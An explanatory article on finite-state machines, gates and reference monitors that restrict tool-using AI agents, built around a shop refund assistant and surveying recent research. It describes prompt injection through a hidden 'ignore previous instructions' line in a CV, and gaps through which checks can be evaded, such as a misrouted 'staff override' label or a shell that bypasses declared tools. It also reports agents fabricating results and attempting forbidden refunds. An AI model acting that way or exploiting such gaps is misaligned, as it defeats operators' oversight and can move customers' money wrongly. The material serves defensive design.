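# Finite-State Machines for Controlling Tool-Using AI Agents, and Their Limits When Requests Are Misrouted

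## What does a state machine add to an agent that uses tools?

Finite-state control limits what an AI agent can do at each stage of a task. A program outside the agent tracks which of a few states the task is in. Each state has a list of actions the agent may take, and the program blocks all other actions. Engineers have long used finite-state machines to run traffic lights, dialogue systems and robots, and in the 2020s developers began attaching them to language models for several different purposes.

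### The agent and its tools

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By itself it can only write. An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools, which are software functions such as a database search or a payment. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. Software runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues until it finishes or reaches a limit. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes most agents as this kind of loop and distinguishes them from workflows, in which code written in advance determines the path. An agent controlled by a state machine is somewhere between the two, because the model still chooses its next step, but from a list that the code supplies.

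Developers usually steer an agent by writing instructions into its prompt, the text that the model receives as input. A shop could tell its agent never to pay a refund before checking that the order qualifies. This makes a wrong payment less likely but cannot rule one out. The model receives the instruction, the customer's message and the tools' results as tokens in one sequence, and it computes the next token from all of them together.

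Prompt injection exploits this by placing text that the agent treats as an instruction in a message, document or tool result. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by using parameterised queries, which keep a user's input in a slot that the database never executes, but a language model has no such slot. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to rank instructions above data or by marking which passages are data, but David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully prevent them. He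 advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent can use, and to rely more on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" that constrain what the system does.

Agents also lose track of their progress when no one is attacking them. In *StateFlow*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) thought it unrealistic to expect a model always to judge its progress on a task correctly. Models have improved a great deal since, yet *StateGate* (2026) still describes agents on complex tasks as highly prone to skipping steps and fabricating results when they check their own compliance. Its remedy is to record the state the agent claims to have reached separately from an authoritative state, which a separate program checks before the agent can move on.

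### What a finite-state machine is

Black (2008), in *finite state machine*, an entry in a dictionary of algorithms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists four parts. The machine has states, one of which is the start state. It has an alphabet of input symbols that it can read, and a transition function, the rule that gives the next state for each pairing of a current state with a symbol. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, give the usual mathematical form, which adds a fifth part:

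(Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F), with δ: Q × Σ → Q

Here Q is the finite set of states, Σ the alphabet, δ the transition function, q₀ the start state and F the set of accept states, in which a run counts as complete. For an agent, the symbols of the alphabet are events, such as "the identity check succeeded" or "the payment went through".

The only memory such a machine has is its current state. Two sessions in the same state therefore get the same treatment from then on, even if one of them got there by mistake. Practical versions usually add guards, which are conditions on data that must hold before a transition or a tool call can go ahead. *SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes guards in its definition, along with actions that the software performs on entering or leaving a state. A shop would use a guard to cap refunds at a certain sum, since a separate state for every possible sum would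 make the machine unmanageable.

### A refund assistant

Take an online shop whose support agent has four tools. `verify_identity` compares the customer's details with the account, `look_up_order` fetches an order, `check_eligibility` compares the order with the refund policy, and `issue_refund` pays the money. The machine has four states:

- **start**: the agent may call only `verify_identity`. A match leads to *identified*.
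- **identified**: the agent may call `look_up_order` and, subject to a guard, `check_eligibility`. A positive result from the eligibility check leads to *refund open*.
- **refund open**: the agent may call `issue_refund`. A completed payment leads to *closed*.
- **closed**: the agent may call nothing.

A gate, the program between the agent and the tools, checks each call against the state machine before it runs and allows or blocks it. The shop also has a router, which labels each customer's request. Routers are usually classifiers or language models. Anthropic recommends routing for similar work, provided the classification is accurate, with general questions, refund requests and technical support each going to their own prompts and tools.

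The shop's router has three labels. For an "order question", the guard on `check_eligibility` stays shut, so the agent can look up orders and no more. The label "refund" opens the guard. The label "staff override" is for employees who have already approved a refund by hand, and it takes the machine straight from *identified* to *refund open*, skipping the eligibility check. There are therefore two ways into the state where money can move:

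δ(identified, eligible) = refund open

δ(identified, staff override) = refund open

The event "eligible" comes from comparing the order with the policy, while "staff override" comes from a classifier's output on free text.

An ordinary session, in which a customer wants the money back for a broken kettle, runs as follows.

| Step | State before | What happens | Result | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
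| 1 | start | agent calls `verify_identity` | details match | identified |
| 2 | identified | router reads the request | label "refund" | identified |
| 3 | identified | agent calls `look_up_order` | one kettle, delivered last week | identified |
| 4 | identified | agent calls `check_eligibility` | eligible | refund open |
| 5 | refund open | agent calls `issue_refund` | payment made | closed |

The gate would have blocked a call to `issue_refund` at step 3, however persuasive the customer's message was and however confidently the model's output stated that the refund was due. But if the router had chosen "staff override" at step 2, the agent could have issued the refund immediately without breaking any of the state machine's rules.

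### Three uses of state machines

Developers use state machines with language models to organise the model's work, constrain its output format, and decide which actions may run. People often confuse these three uses because their diagrams look alike.

A state machine can organise an agent's work by giving the model a short instruction for each step. Wu and colleagues used this approach to make models more reliable and cheaper to run on tasks with many steps. Their machine for answering questions from a database has the states Init, Observe, Solve, Verify, Error and End, and each working state has its own instruction. They tested it on 1,034 database tasks against ReAct, a common method in which one long prompt has the model alternate between thoughts and actions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 succeeded in 63.7% of the tasks with the machine and 50.7% with ReAct, which cost nearly five times as much. GPT-4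 succeeded in 69.3% with the machine and 60.2% with ReAct. Some of the gain for GPT-3.5 came from a better procedure, since a ReAct prompt rewritten along similar lines reached 57.7%. For GPT-4, the rewritten prompt did slightly worse than the original.

None of this restrains the model. In the database task, the machine picks the next state only after the model's command has run, based on the result. An error message leads to Error, and a successful query leads to Verify. A harmful command would therefore do its damage before the machine could respond. Some transitions also depend on a language model's evaluation, as when the model checks its own answer in Verify.

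Chen and colleagues extended the idea with nested states, and let either a fixed rule or a language model choose the next transition. One of their machines is a router that sorts questions about a scene by type. For counting questions, the model only picks out the relevant objects, and ordinary code counts them. Across three kinds of task and five models per task, the machines improved results in 12 of 15 cases. They helped the smaller models every time but the larger ones in only three of six cases, and GPT-4o did slightly worse on the scene questions with the machine (88.3%) than without it (90.7%). The researchers had tuned the machines on small models, which may explain part of this difference, and they suspect that larger models would benefit on harder tasks. However, the tests used models from 2024, and a developer who only wants better answers from a current model may have less to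 gain.

*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) describes a photonics research assistant that also uses a state machine. The machine takes a question through checks of relevance and confidence, and stops searching after five unsuccessful rounds. In their review of earlier work, Bhavsar and colleagues distinguish state machines that constrain output from those that orchestrate workflows.

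**Constraining the format.** Software can run a tool call only if it is well formed, but a model that writes freely sometimes leaves out a bracket or a field. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) reframed text generation as moves between the states of a finite-state machine, where each state determines which tokens can come next. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, the software masks the tokens that the current state doesn't allow, and the model picks from the rest. If the format requires a number after the word "amount", the model cannot write anything else there.

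The method guarantees that a call is in the right format, but the call can still be wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this on BFCL, a benchmark that compares a model's tool calls with the expected function and arguments. The constraint did not change accuracy for the Llama and Mistral models in the test, which already wrote valid calls every time. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct ones by only 5.5. A constraint can also lower accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues made a small Llama model fit its reasoning into a fixed format, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 66.2% to 48.9%. The score rose to 77.9% when the model reasoned freely and the constraint applied only to the final answer. A Gemma model's score on the same problems did not fall under the full constraint, so the effect depends on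 the model. For the shop, a format constraint would ensure that an `issue_refund` call includes an order number and an amount, but not that the customer should get the refund.

**Deciding which actions may run.** A state machine can decide whether to allow each tool call before it takes effect. In *Soteria* (2026), for example, the system rejects any call to a tool that the current state does not list, and the model then has to try something else. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor for agents in much the same way as a finite-state machine, with an initial state, a function that decides each request, and a function that updates the state after each step of the agent. The update can remove tools, for example after the agent has read untrusted text. These checks are useful even when the model plans well, because a very capable model still reads messages from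 strangers, and the checks do not rely on the model to judge those messages correctly.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has an old standard for a component of this kind. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account, someone already past the door. The report's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. It sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

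- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can switch it off.
- Every access must go through it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied the list to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. GCOS III failed to check every access, because most of the system ran in a mode that suspended the check on memory limits. Treating the whole operating system as the checking mechanism did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

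Recent agent designs adopt these requirements. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) cites the 1972 report for its own monitor, and *Causality Laundering* (2026) addresses each requirement for a gate named ARM. ARM is the only connection between the model and the tool server, so all tool calls pass through it. It runs as a separate process whose rules the agent cannot edit. Its decisions come from four layers of fixed checks that engineers can test one at a time.

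Complete coverage is hard to achieve. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where software dispatches tool calls can observe only the actions that the agent declares. If the shop's agent also had a tool for running code, a script might contact the payment service without calling `issue_refund`. *Kairos* therefore places its monitor at the boundary of an isolated system, where all incoming and outgoing traffic has to pass.

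A finite-state machine works best when it is small. The refund machine has four states and a handful of transitions, and a person can check them all in a few minutes. *Agenra* (2026) applies formal checking to a richer set of rules. Its decision core runs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and its developers proved properties of the core before putting it to use. The core can confirm only that a human approval exists, and the proof doesn't cover whether the reviewer was right to approve.

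In the 1972 report, Anderson similarly wrote that the whole concept presupposes positive identification of all users at all times, which other parts of the system have to provide. In the refund assistant, `verify_identity` establishes which customer is writing. The label "staff override" also implies that the writer is an employee with authority to approve refunds, but the only support for this is the wording of the request. The router that assigns the label may be a language model with billions of parameters, which no one can test completely.

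## How does the machine decide whether a tool call may run?

Whichever label the router assigns, the gate handles every tool call by the same short procedure. The agent proposes a call, and the gate looks up the current state, checks that the state lists the tool, and tests the guard. Only then does the tool run. The state changes after the tool has returned a confirmed result. In pseudocode:

The machine checks each tool call against three conditions in order. It blocks the call if an earlier call is still unresolved, if the current state doesn't allow the tool, or if the call's arguments and the stored data don't meet the condition set for that tool in that state. When it blocks a call, it returns the reason.

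    pending = (tool, args)
    result  = run(tool, args)

    if result is a confirmed success:
        save the relevant facts in store
        state   = δ(state, event(result))
        pending = none
    else if result is a confirmed failure:
        pending = none            # the state stays as it was
    return result                 # no clear answer: pending stays set
```

The gate keeps `state`, `store` and `pending`, and the agent cannot write to them. The store holds facts that the guards need, such as the price of an order or the router's label.

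Suppose the customer with the broken kettle has passed the identity check, so the refund machine is in the *identified* state. The agent immediately calls `issue_refund` for the kettle's full price of £30. The list for *identified* contains only `look_up_order` and `check_eligibility`, so the gate blocks the call. The payment service never receives a request, and the state remains *identified*.

The agent then calls `check_eligibility`. The order qualifies, so the machine moves to *refund open*. The agent repeats its first call unchanged. This time the state lists `issue_refund`, and the guard confirms that £30 is no more than the price of the order. The payment service reports the payment, and the machine moves to *closed*.

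An agent whose tool call is blocked needs to learn that the call failed. Thea, a robot control system described in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), runs checks that the model cannot skip. These checks can block or rewrite a call, and Thea reports a blocked call to the model like any other failed call. Some agents will keep trying, so *StateGate* stops the run and issues a failure report once the agent has used up its retries.

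### What counts as a confirmed result

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give each tool a contract in the style of Hoare logic, a 1969 method for reasoning about programs. They write it as {P} t {Q}. The precondition P must hold in the recorded state S before tool t may run, and the postcondition Q must hold for the result r before r may change the record:

Sₖ₊₁ = Update(Sₖ, r) if r satisfies Q, and Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ otherwise

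This rule keeps malformed results out of the record, but it does not undo what the tool has already done. If a payment service transfers the money and then returns a garbled reply, the rule discards the reply and leaves the record as it was before the payment. Keeping the old state is safe for a search tool but dangerous for `issue_refund`, so the pseudocode treats an unclear answer differently from a failure.

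The machine should not treat a step as done just because the agent says it is. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) built a machine that marks a step as done only when it has a receipt for it, meaning a valid booking with the right codes.

They used this machine to measure how much enforcement adds to informing the model. Their agents worked through procurement projects in which the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and sometimes ordered one again. With only the conversation, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B handled 38% of the projects without error. Showing it an accurate checklist at every turn raised this to 55%. A direct instruction at every turn, such as "already done", raised it to 84%, and a gate that also refused wrong bookings raised it to 98%. In one case, the user mentioned a finished step again without ordering a repeat,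 and the model booked it a second time even though the checklist listed it as done.

These figures are for the model without step-by-step reasoning at each turn. With reasoning, the instruction and the gate no longer differed significantly. On a separate test of airline customer service, the gate raised the same model's success rate from 39% to 54%, but it did not help a smaller model that rarely broke the rules even without it. On another test, the agent had to recognise from free text when it was time to act, and enforcing that judgement made the smaller model perform worse than it did with no help. In the procurement test, the gate's component for matching requests to steps was right at least 99.7% of the time, but it worked under easier conditions than most routers face.

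### Why the order matters

For an action that can't be reversed, such as a payment, the machine must check the call, run the tool, and then update the state, in that order. If the tool runs before the check, the money is already gone by the time the gate detects a violation. If the state changes to *closed* before the payment goes through and the payment then fails, the customer gets nothing and the agent can't try again.

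The right order still leaves some gaps. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) notes that a tool's response can time out after the tool has already made its change. A gate that treated the timeout as a failure would stay in *refund open*, and the agent could pay the customer twice. In the pseudocode, `pending` stays set and blocks further calls until a person or another program finds out what happened. *ADF-EA* (2026) likewise restricts what the agent may request next while an outcome is unresolved. It also cites a system that looks up the outcome before retrying and uses idempotency keys, which are unique numbers attached to payments so that the payment service recognises and ignores a second copy of the same request.

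Setting `pending` before the tool runs also prevents conflicts when an agent proposes several calls at once. Without it, two refunds could both pass the check in *refund open* before either moved the machine to *closed*. The gate must handle the calls one at a time.

A harder problem is that facts can change between the check and the action, which is called a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Suppose the agent confirms at 10:00 that a kettle qualifies for a refund, a colleague on the phone refunds it at 10:01, and the agent refunds it again at 10:02. The machine behaves correctly throughout, because it received no event for the phone call.

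A gate could compare version numbers and block the payment if the order has changed since the check. Zheng and colleagues point out that this also blocks payments after harmless changes, such as a new audit note. They contrast it with retesting the condition itself at the moment of the write, which distinguishes changes that matter from those that don't. *Mind the Gap* (2025) closes the gap between check and use by merging tools. A language model labelled the pairs of tools that form a risky check followed by a use. A finite-state monitor watches for those pairs, and the system replaces each pair with a single tool that performs both steps as one operation. The shop could merge `check_eligibility` and `issue_refund` this way, provided the database locks the order in the meantime.

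Human approval lengthens the gap between testing the guard and running the call. OpenAI's developer documentation advises pausing ambiguous or high-risk actions for approval before the tool runs, and refusing them if the review times out. The order may change during the review. For delayed calls, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires the condition to hold in every state the system could be in until the call runs. A shop that cannot meet this standard should at least test the guard again after approval.

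### Hiding tools and blocking calls

A developer can apply the list of allowed tools before the model writes a call, while it is writing the call, or after it has finished.

The machine can act before any call is made, by leaving disallowed tools out of the model's prompt. A model is unlikely to call `issue_refund` if it has never seen the name, and a shorter list makes choosing easier. But the name may still appear earlier in the conversation, or an attacker may supply it, so the system also needs a check that refuses disallowed calls. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) tested this with OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents. A server offered a small arithmetic tool, withdrew it and later restored it. OpenHands carried out 12 of the 13 calls and tool changes in the test. The other was a call to the withdrawn tool, which a check at dispatch refused.

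Hiding tools is also only as precise as the rule that selects which ones to hide. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on customer-management software, where a router assigns each request to a topic and the topic determines the tools. Sixteen systems each attempted 136 tasks that restricted the use of some tool. In 57.4% of the 2,176 runs, the agent had a restricted tool in its list at some point. In one task, a user asked to cancel an appointment, which the rules prohibited. The router correctly recognised a scheduling request in all 16 runs, but the scheduling tools included the one for cancelling, and the agents called it 19 times for that appointment. The underlying software rejected every call because it checked who owned the appointment, a rule that no list of tools by topic could have expressed.

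Changing the tool list in the middle of a task can also raise costs and confuse the model. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) reports on building Manus, a general-purpose agent. Model providers cache their calculations for text they have already processed and charge less for reusing them. At the time, a million input tokens for Claude Sonnet cost $0.30 if cached and $3 if not. Tool descriptions usually appear near the beginning of the prompt, so removing one forces the provider to reprocess everything after it. Ji also found that models become confused when the earlier conversation refers to tools that no longer exist. Manus therefore keeps all the descriptions in place and uses a state machine to mask the tokens that would begin a disallowed tool name. All browser tools have names starting with `browser_` and all command-line tools have names starting with `shell_`, so one mask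 covers a whole group.

The pseudocode blocks tool calls at dispatch. This works with any model, and the gate can check the complete call, including all its arguments. The drawback is that each blocked call wastes an attempt.

Tool calls can also be blocked without using states. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing separate rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. For example, a bank transfer can trigger a rule that checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a different action or have a language model reconsider the plan. In tests on coding agents, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions and added only milliseconds. The main difference from a state machine is that AgentSpec allows any action that matches no rule, whereas the refund machine blocks any action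 that the current state does not list. If the shop added a tool for changing bank details and forgot to write a rule for it, AgentSpec would let the agent use it immediately, while the refund machine would block it.

### Agent-C: checking calls as the model writes them

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, moved the check into the generation of the call. Their system, Agent-C, has no list of states. It keeps the whole trace of the session, recording each call with its arguments, its output and some facts about the tools' data just before the call. The developer writes rules about the trace. Three kinds concern order:

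- **Before**: a call to one tool requires an earlier call to another.
- **After**: a call to one tool requires a later call to another.
- **Seq**: the session must contain two given calls in the given order.

Two further kinds, **Forall** and **Exists**, state that every call to a tool meets a condition, or that at least one does. Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic. For a rule Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂), where P and P′ are tools and φ₁ and φ₂ are conditions on the data, the translation is:

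∀t: (call t is to P and φ₁ holds) ⇒ ∃t′ < t: (call t′ is to P′ and φ₂ holds)

In one of the tested rules, P is `get_order_details` and P′ is a search for the user's account by email. The rule's condition φ₂ requires that the search found a user and that the order exists and belongs to that user.

Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace τ and passes the trace and the rules Ψ to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. The call may run if τ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable, meaning at least one continuation of the session would obey every rule. For example, if a rule requires an agent to close any file it opens, the agent may still open a file, because it can close it later. If Z3 finds no solution, or gives no answer within two minutes, the call does not run.

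With an open model, Agent-C can intervene while the model is writing a call. The model writes the tool's name and then the arguments one by one, and Agent-C deletes any argument of the wrong type and has the model write it again. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads the facts it needs from the tools' data and uses Z3 to check whether the call is allowed. If it isn't, Agent-C goes back to the point before the tool's name and the model tries again. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give outsiders the token probabilities that this requires. For their models, Agent-C checks the finished call and prompts the model again if the call fails, which amounts to blocking at dispatch with automatic retries. After a fixed number of failed attempts, both versions issue a harmless call that records an error.

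Kamath et al. prove that if a trace satisfies the rules and their procedure returns a call, the trace still satisfies the rules after that call. The proof is short because the algorithm returns a call only after a positive result from Z3. It assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime, an assumption that the colleague on the telephone violates.

They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. For comparison, they wrote the same policies as AgentSpec rules and also gave them to DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against a policy in plain English. These are the retail results:

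| Model | Safeguard | Followed every rule | Completed the task within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |

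The 100% follows from the theorem, so that column mainly confirms that the program matches the proof. The last column is more informative, because a gate can achieve full compliance by blocking everything. Agent-C raised the values in that column in almost every test. An exception was the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, where AgentSpec reached 38.7% and Agent-C 35.8%. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which counts a finished task as a failure if the agent broke a rule.

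The researchers also wrote 17 retail conversations in which the user wanted something forbidden, such as another customer's order details. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful task in 29.4% of these and GPT-5 in 3.9%. With Agent-C, neither model completed it in any of them. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may refuse such requests more often, but the result with Agent-C does not depend on the model refusing.

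Checking during generation wasted less text and made the agent somewhat more successful. With the small Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks, the version that steps back threw away about 18 tokens per use of the agent, against 257 for the version that prompts again, and it completed 42.1% of the tasks rather than 36.5%. Both versions followed every rule, so the guarantee comes from the check itself. Agent-C did make the agent noticeably slower. An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 without.

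Some policies require the customer's explicit consent, so the researchers added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records that consent in the trace. The agent calls it after reading the conversation. Z3 can verify that the record exists, but not that the model understood the customer correctly, so the 100% does not rule out actions the customer never agreed to.

### Phase guards for coding agents

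Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, applies a state machine to software development, where a task can run for hours and involve several agents. The states are phases such as specification, design, implementation, testing and review. The machine controls when one phase may end and the next may begin:

- A phase cannot start until the previous one has ended, and it cannot end if it never started.
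- If the phase requires certain specialist agents, it cannot end without a receipt for each of them.
- On larger tasks, the specification phase cannot end without a receipt from a reviewer.
- If an agent has delegated work that writes files, the phase cannot end until a security scan of the changes comes back clean.

An agent also gets only three attempts to repair its own errors before the machine calls in a human. If a human reviewer rejects the work, the phase restarts and the count of attempts resets.

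All of this is ordinary code, and Madatha rightly observes that no persuasive prompt can get around it. The weak point is that the evidence comes from the coding agent itself, which calls the helper programs that record delegations and advance the phases. The agent also reports which files it changed for which requirement, a step Madatha describes as cooperative. If it edits a file without reporting it, the warning comes only after the edit. The phase guards thus prevent the project from moving to the next phase, but they do not stop an individual action within a phase.

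The system relies on permission lists and hooks, small programs that run before a command does, to control individual actions. The protection depends on the coding tool. Claude Code rejects tools outside the agent's list and runs a hook before every file change and shell command. Cursor runs one before shell commands. In June 2026, Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro did little or nothing to enforce an agent's declared permissions.

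Madatha tested the controls by deliberately breaking the rules. The controls caught all 10 altered files, all 15 agents with too many permissions and all 20 forbidden commands, and the phase machine rejected transitions that were out of order or lacked a receipt or a scan. As he stresses, these tests only confirm that the detectors recognise violations designed to match them.

### When one tool contains many actions

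A state machine can distinguish only the symbols in its alphabet. The refund assistant's four tool names make a good alphabet because each stands for one kind of action. But a shell, the text interface through which programmers control a computer, lets an agent read files, delete them, install software and send data across the internet, and all of these reach the gate as calls to one tool named `shell`. If a state allows `shell`, leaving `delete_file` off the list does little to stop the agent from deleting files.

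Under Madatha's permission levels, agents that only read, or only write documents in certain folders, get no shell. Agents at the three higher levels do, and the system compares each of their commands with patterns taken from known attacks, such as downloading a script and running it immediately. AgentSpec has a similar test for destructive commands such as `rm`, which deletes files. These patterns catch familiar mistakes and attacks, but an agent can write the same action in many ways. It can delete a file with `rm`, with the `-delete` option of the search command `find`, or with two lines of Python saved under an innocent name and run later.

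Developers can gain more control by replacing the shell with narrow tools such as `run_tests` and `commit_changes`. Each name then has a limited meaning again, so a list of names restricts what the agent can do. However, the agent can no longer improvise, which is much of what makes a shell useful. Where the work needs a real shell or a tool for running code, the environment has to impose the effective limits, as the *Kairos* monitor does at the boundary of an isolated system.

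An alphabet can also have more than one symbol for a tool. The shop could divide `issue_refund` into "refund up to £50" and "refund above £50", and allow the larger refund only after a manager approves it. A small program would sort the calls by comparing the amount with £50. If the symbols were "reasonable refund" and "unreasonable refund", the sorting would need a classifier, and its errors could lead the machine to allow or block the wrong calls.

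### Guards that remember

Many rules depend on facts that are awkward to record in a plain list of states. *Turnslide* (Fainman, Kadlecová and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car with three yes/no variables: whether the doors are locked, whether the brake pedal is pressed and whether the engine is running. The tool `startEngine` has a guard that requires locked doors and a pressed brake. A plain machine would need up to eight states to represent the car, one for each combination, and every further yes/no variable would double the number. Fainman and colleagues use state machines to generate training conversations for small models, and compare these machines with simpler graphs that record only which tool may follow which. Such a graph might allow `startEngine` after `pressBrakePedal`, but it does not record whether the doors were locked earlier.

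The refund machine needs this kind of memory too. The state *refund open* records that an order has passed the eligibility check, but not which one. Suppose a customer has bought a £30 kettle, which qualifies for a refund, and a £900 laptop, which doesn't. The agent checks the kettle, the machine moves to *refund open*, and the agent calls `issue_refund` for the laptop. The state lists the tool, and £900 is no more than the price of the laptop, so the gate lets the payment through. To prevent this, the gate has to save the order number when the check succeeds and compare it later:

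```
guard[refund open, issue_refund] =
    args.order       == store.eligible_order  and
    args.amount      <= store.price           and
    args.destination == store.payment_method
```

The condition on the destination addresses a case from the τ-bench tests. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded that the refund go to a PayPal account and threatened to complain. The written policy prohibited such a refund, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the payment. Agent-C compared the account in the call with the one in the order database and blocked the payment.

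Such guards enforce a policy only as well as their conditions express it. The policy in that test allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The published rule for gift cards checks whether the payment method's text contains "gift_card". On its own, this condition would accept the number of a gift card that does not exist or belongs to someone else, unless the payment tool catches the error.

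A small machine that stores values can enforce rules about particular orders, amounts and accounts. If its storage has no size limit, however, it is more than a finite-state machine and harder to analyse. The order number, price and payment method come from the shop's database, which the customer cannot edit. The machine stores the router's label with these values, and the guard on `check_eligibility` reads it in the same way.

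## Where do the states and rules come from?

A gate enforces only the states and rules it is given, and it enforces them even if they are wrong. A developer can write them by hand, compile them from a policy document, learn them from traces of past sessions, or have a model generate them for a single task. Each method has a typical error.

### Writing the machine by hand

The refund machine is written by hand. The typical error with this method is a gap or an overly broad rule. The writer overlooks it because they check the rules against the same understanding of the policy they used to write them.

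Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, encountered both faults. They wrote 16 rules for an airline's customer-service policy and nine for a retailer's, to measure how often agents broke them. To check the rules, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 tool calls as well and compared the disagreements with the transcripts. The retail rules had missed three violations. One call sent a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card, and two exchanged an item for itself. After the researchers added two rules for these cases, the measured violation rate of an agent without a gate rose from 27.7% to 30.8%. Claude's judgments were also unreliable, since 30 of the 77 disagreements came from Claude misreading facts in the transcript.

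One of the airline rules blocked too much. The policy bars basic-economy passengers from changing their flights but lets them upgrade their cabin. The same tool handles both, and the rule blocked every call to it for a basic-economy booking.

In larger workflows, errors can also lie in the connections between parts. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) gives an example from Wikipedia moderation. Users appeal against a ban by writing on a page, so a ban that covers all pages makes the appeal impossible. The paper presents twelve rules for detecting such flaws before a workflow runs. One requires every ban to pass through a single decision point, and another requires the system to merge several reports of an event before they affect an account.

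Their checker found every flaw they had planted in a set of 48 workflows, half of which were faulty. It also gave the expected results on 168 variants that arranged the same logic differently. Since the planted flaws violated the twelve rules, the perfect score shows that the program implements those rules correctly. Flandre and colleagues state that the score does not show whether the rules cover the flaws of real workflows.

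### Compiling a policy document

Many companies already have a written policy, and a compiler can turn it into rules for a gate. NOMOS, the system that Yu and colleagues built, does this in four passes:

1. A parser splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, and repeats this five times. It may use only conditions from a fixed vocabulary that a person has prepared.
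3. Ordinary code checks the candidates against the list of tools, repairs or rejects faulty ones, and keeps those that won a majority across the five attempts.
4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the clause it came from, and a log of all repairs and rejections.

A finished rule has five parts:

r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

The predicate is a condition that code can evaluate, such as `cabin_is_basic_economy`. A FORBIDDEN rule blocks the listed tools while the predicate holds, and a PRECONDITION rule blocks them until it holds. If a fact the predicate needs is missing, a PRECONDITION rule blocks the call but a FORBIDDEN rule lets it through, so the compiler defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

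NOMOS's gate keeps a record of facts instead of named states. These facts determine which calls may run, much as the state and the store do in the refund machine. They come only from tool results and the user's messages, so the record does not change if the agent writes that the user has approved a transfer. A user's confirmation covers one attempted change, so the agent must ask again before retrying a failed booking.

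The checks in the third pass, which the researchers call static verification, address a problem that a human author would rarely cause. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication. With that rule in force, no conversation could have got past its first step. Static verification enforces these requirements:

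- A rule must not block the tools that satisfy its own condition.
- Rules about confirmation apply only to tools that change data. One candidate would have made the agent ask for approval before looking up a flight.
- If a condition reads an argument, the tools it guards must have that argument.
- If a condition needs a tool to satisfy it, that tool must exist. One airline rule demanded authentication, although the airline's agent had no tool for it.
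- A rule for "all tools" needs a narrower list, or the compiler rejects it.
- Two rules must not demand contradictory states for the same tool.

The checks found defects in 29 of the 79 airline candidates and 7 of the 53 retail candidates. After voting and removing duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate experiment, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. They used gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model, but a frontier model made some of the same mistakes.

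All these checks compare names in the rules with names in the tool list. They can show that a rule can work, but not that it means the same as its clause. They also check each rule for deadlocks separately, so they can miss two rules that block each other's tools forever.

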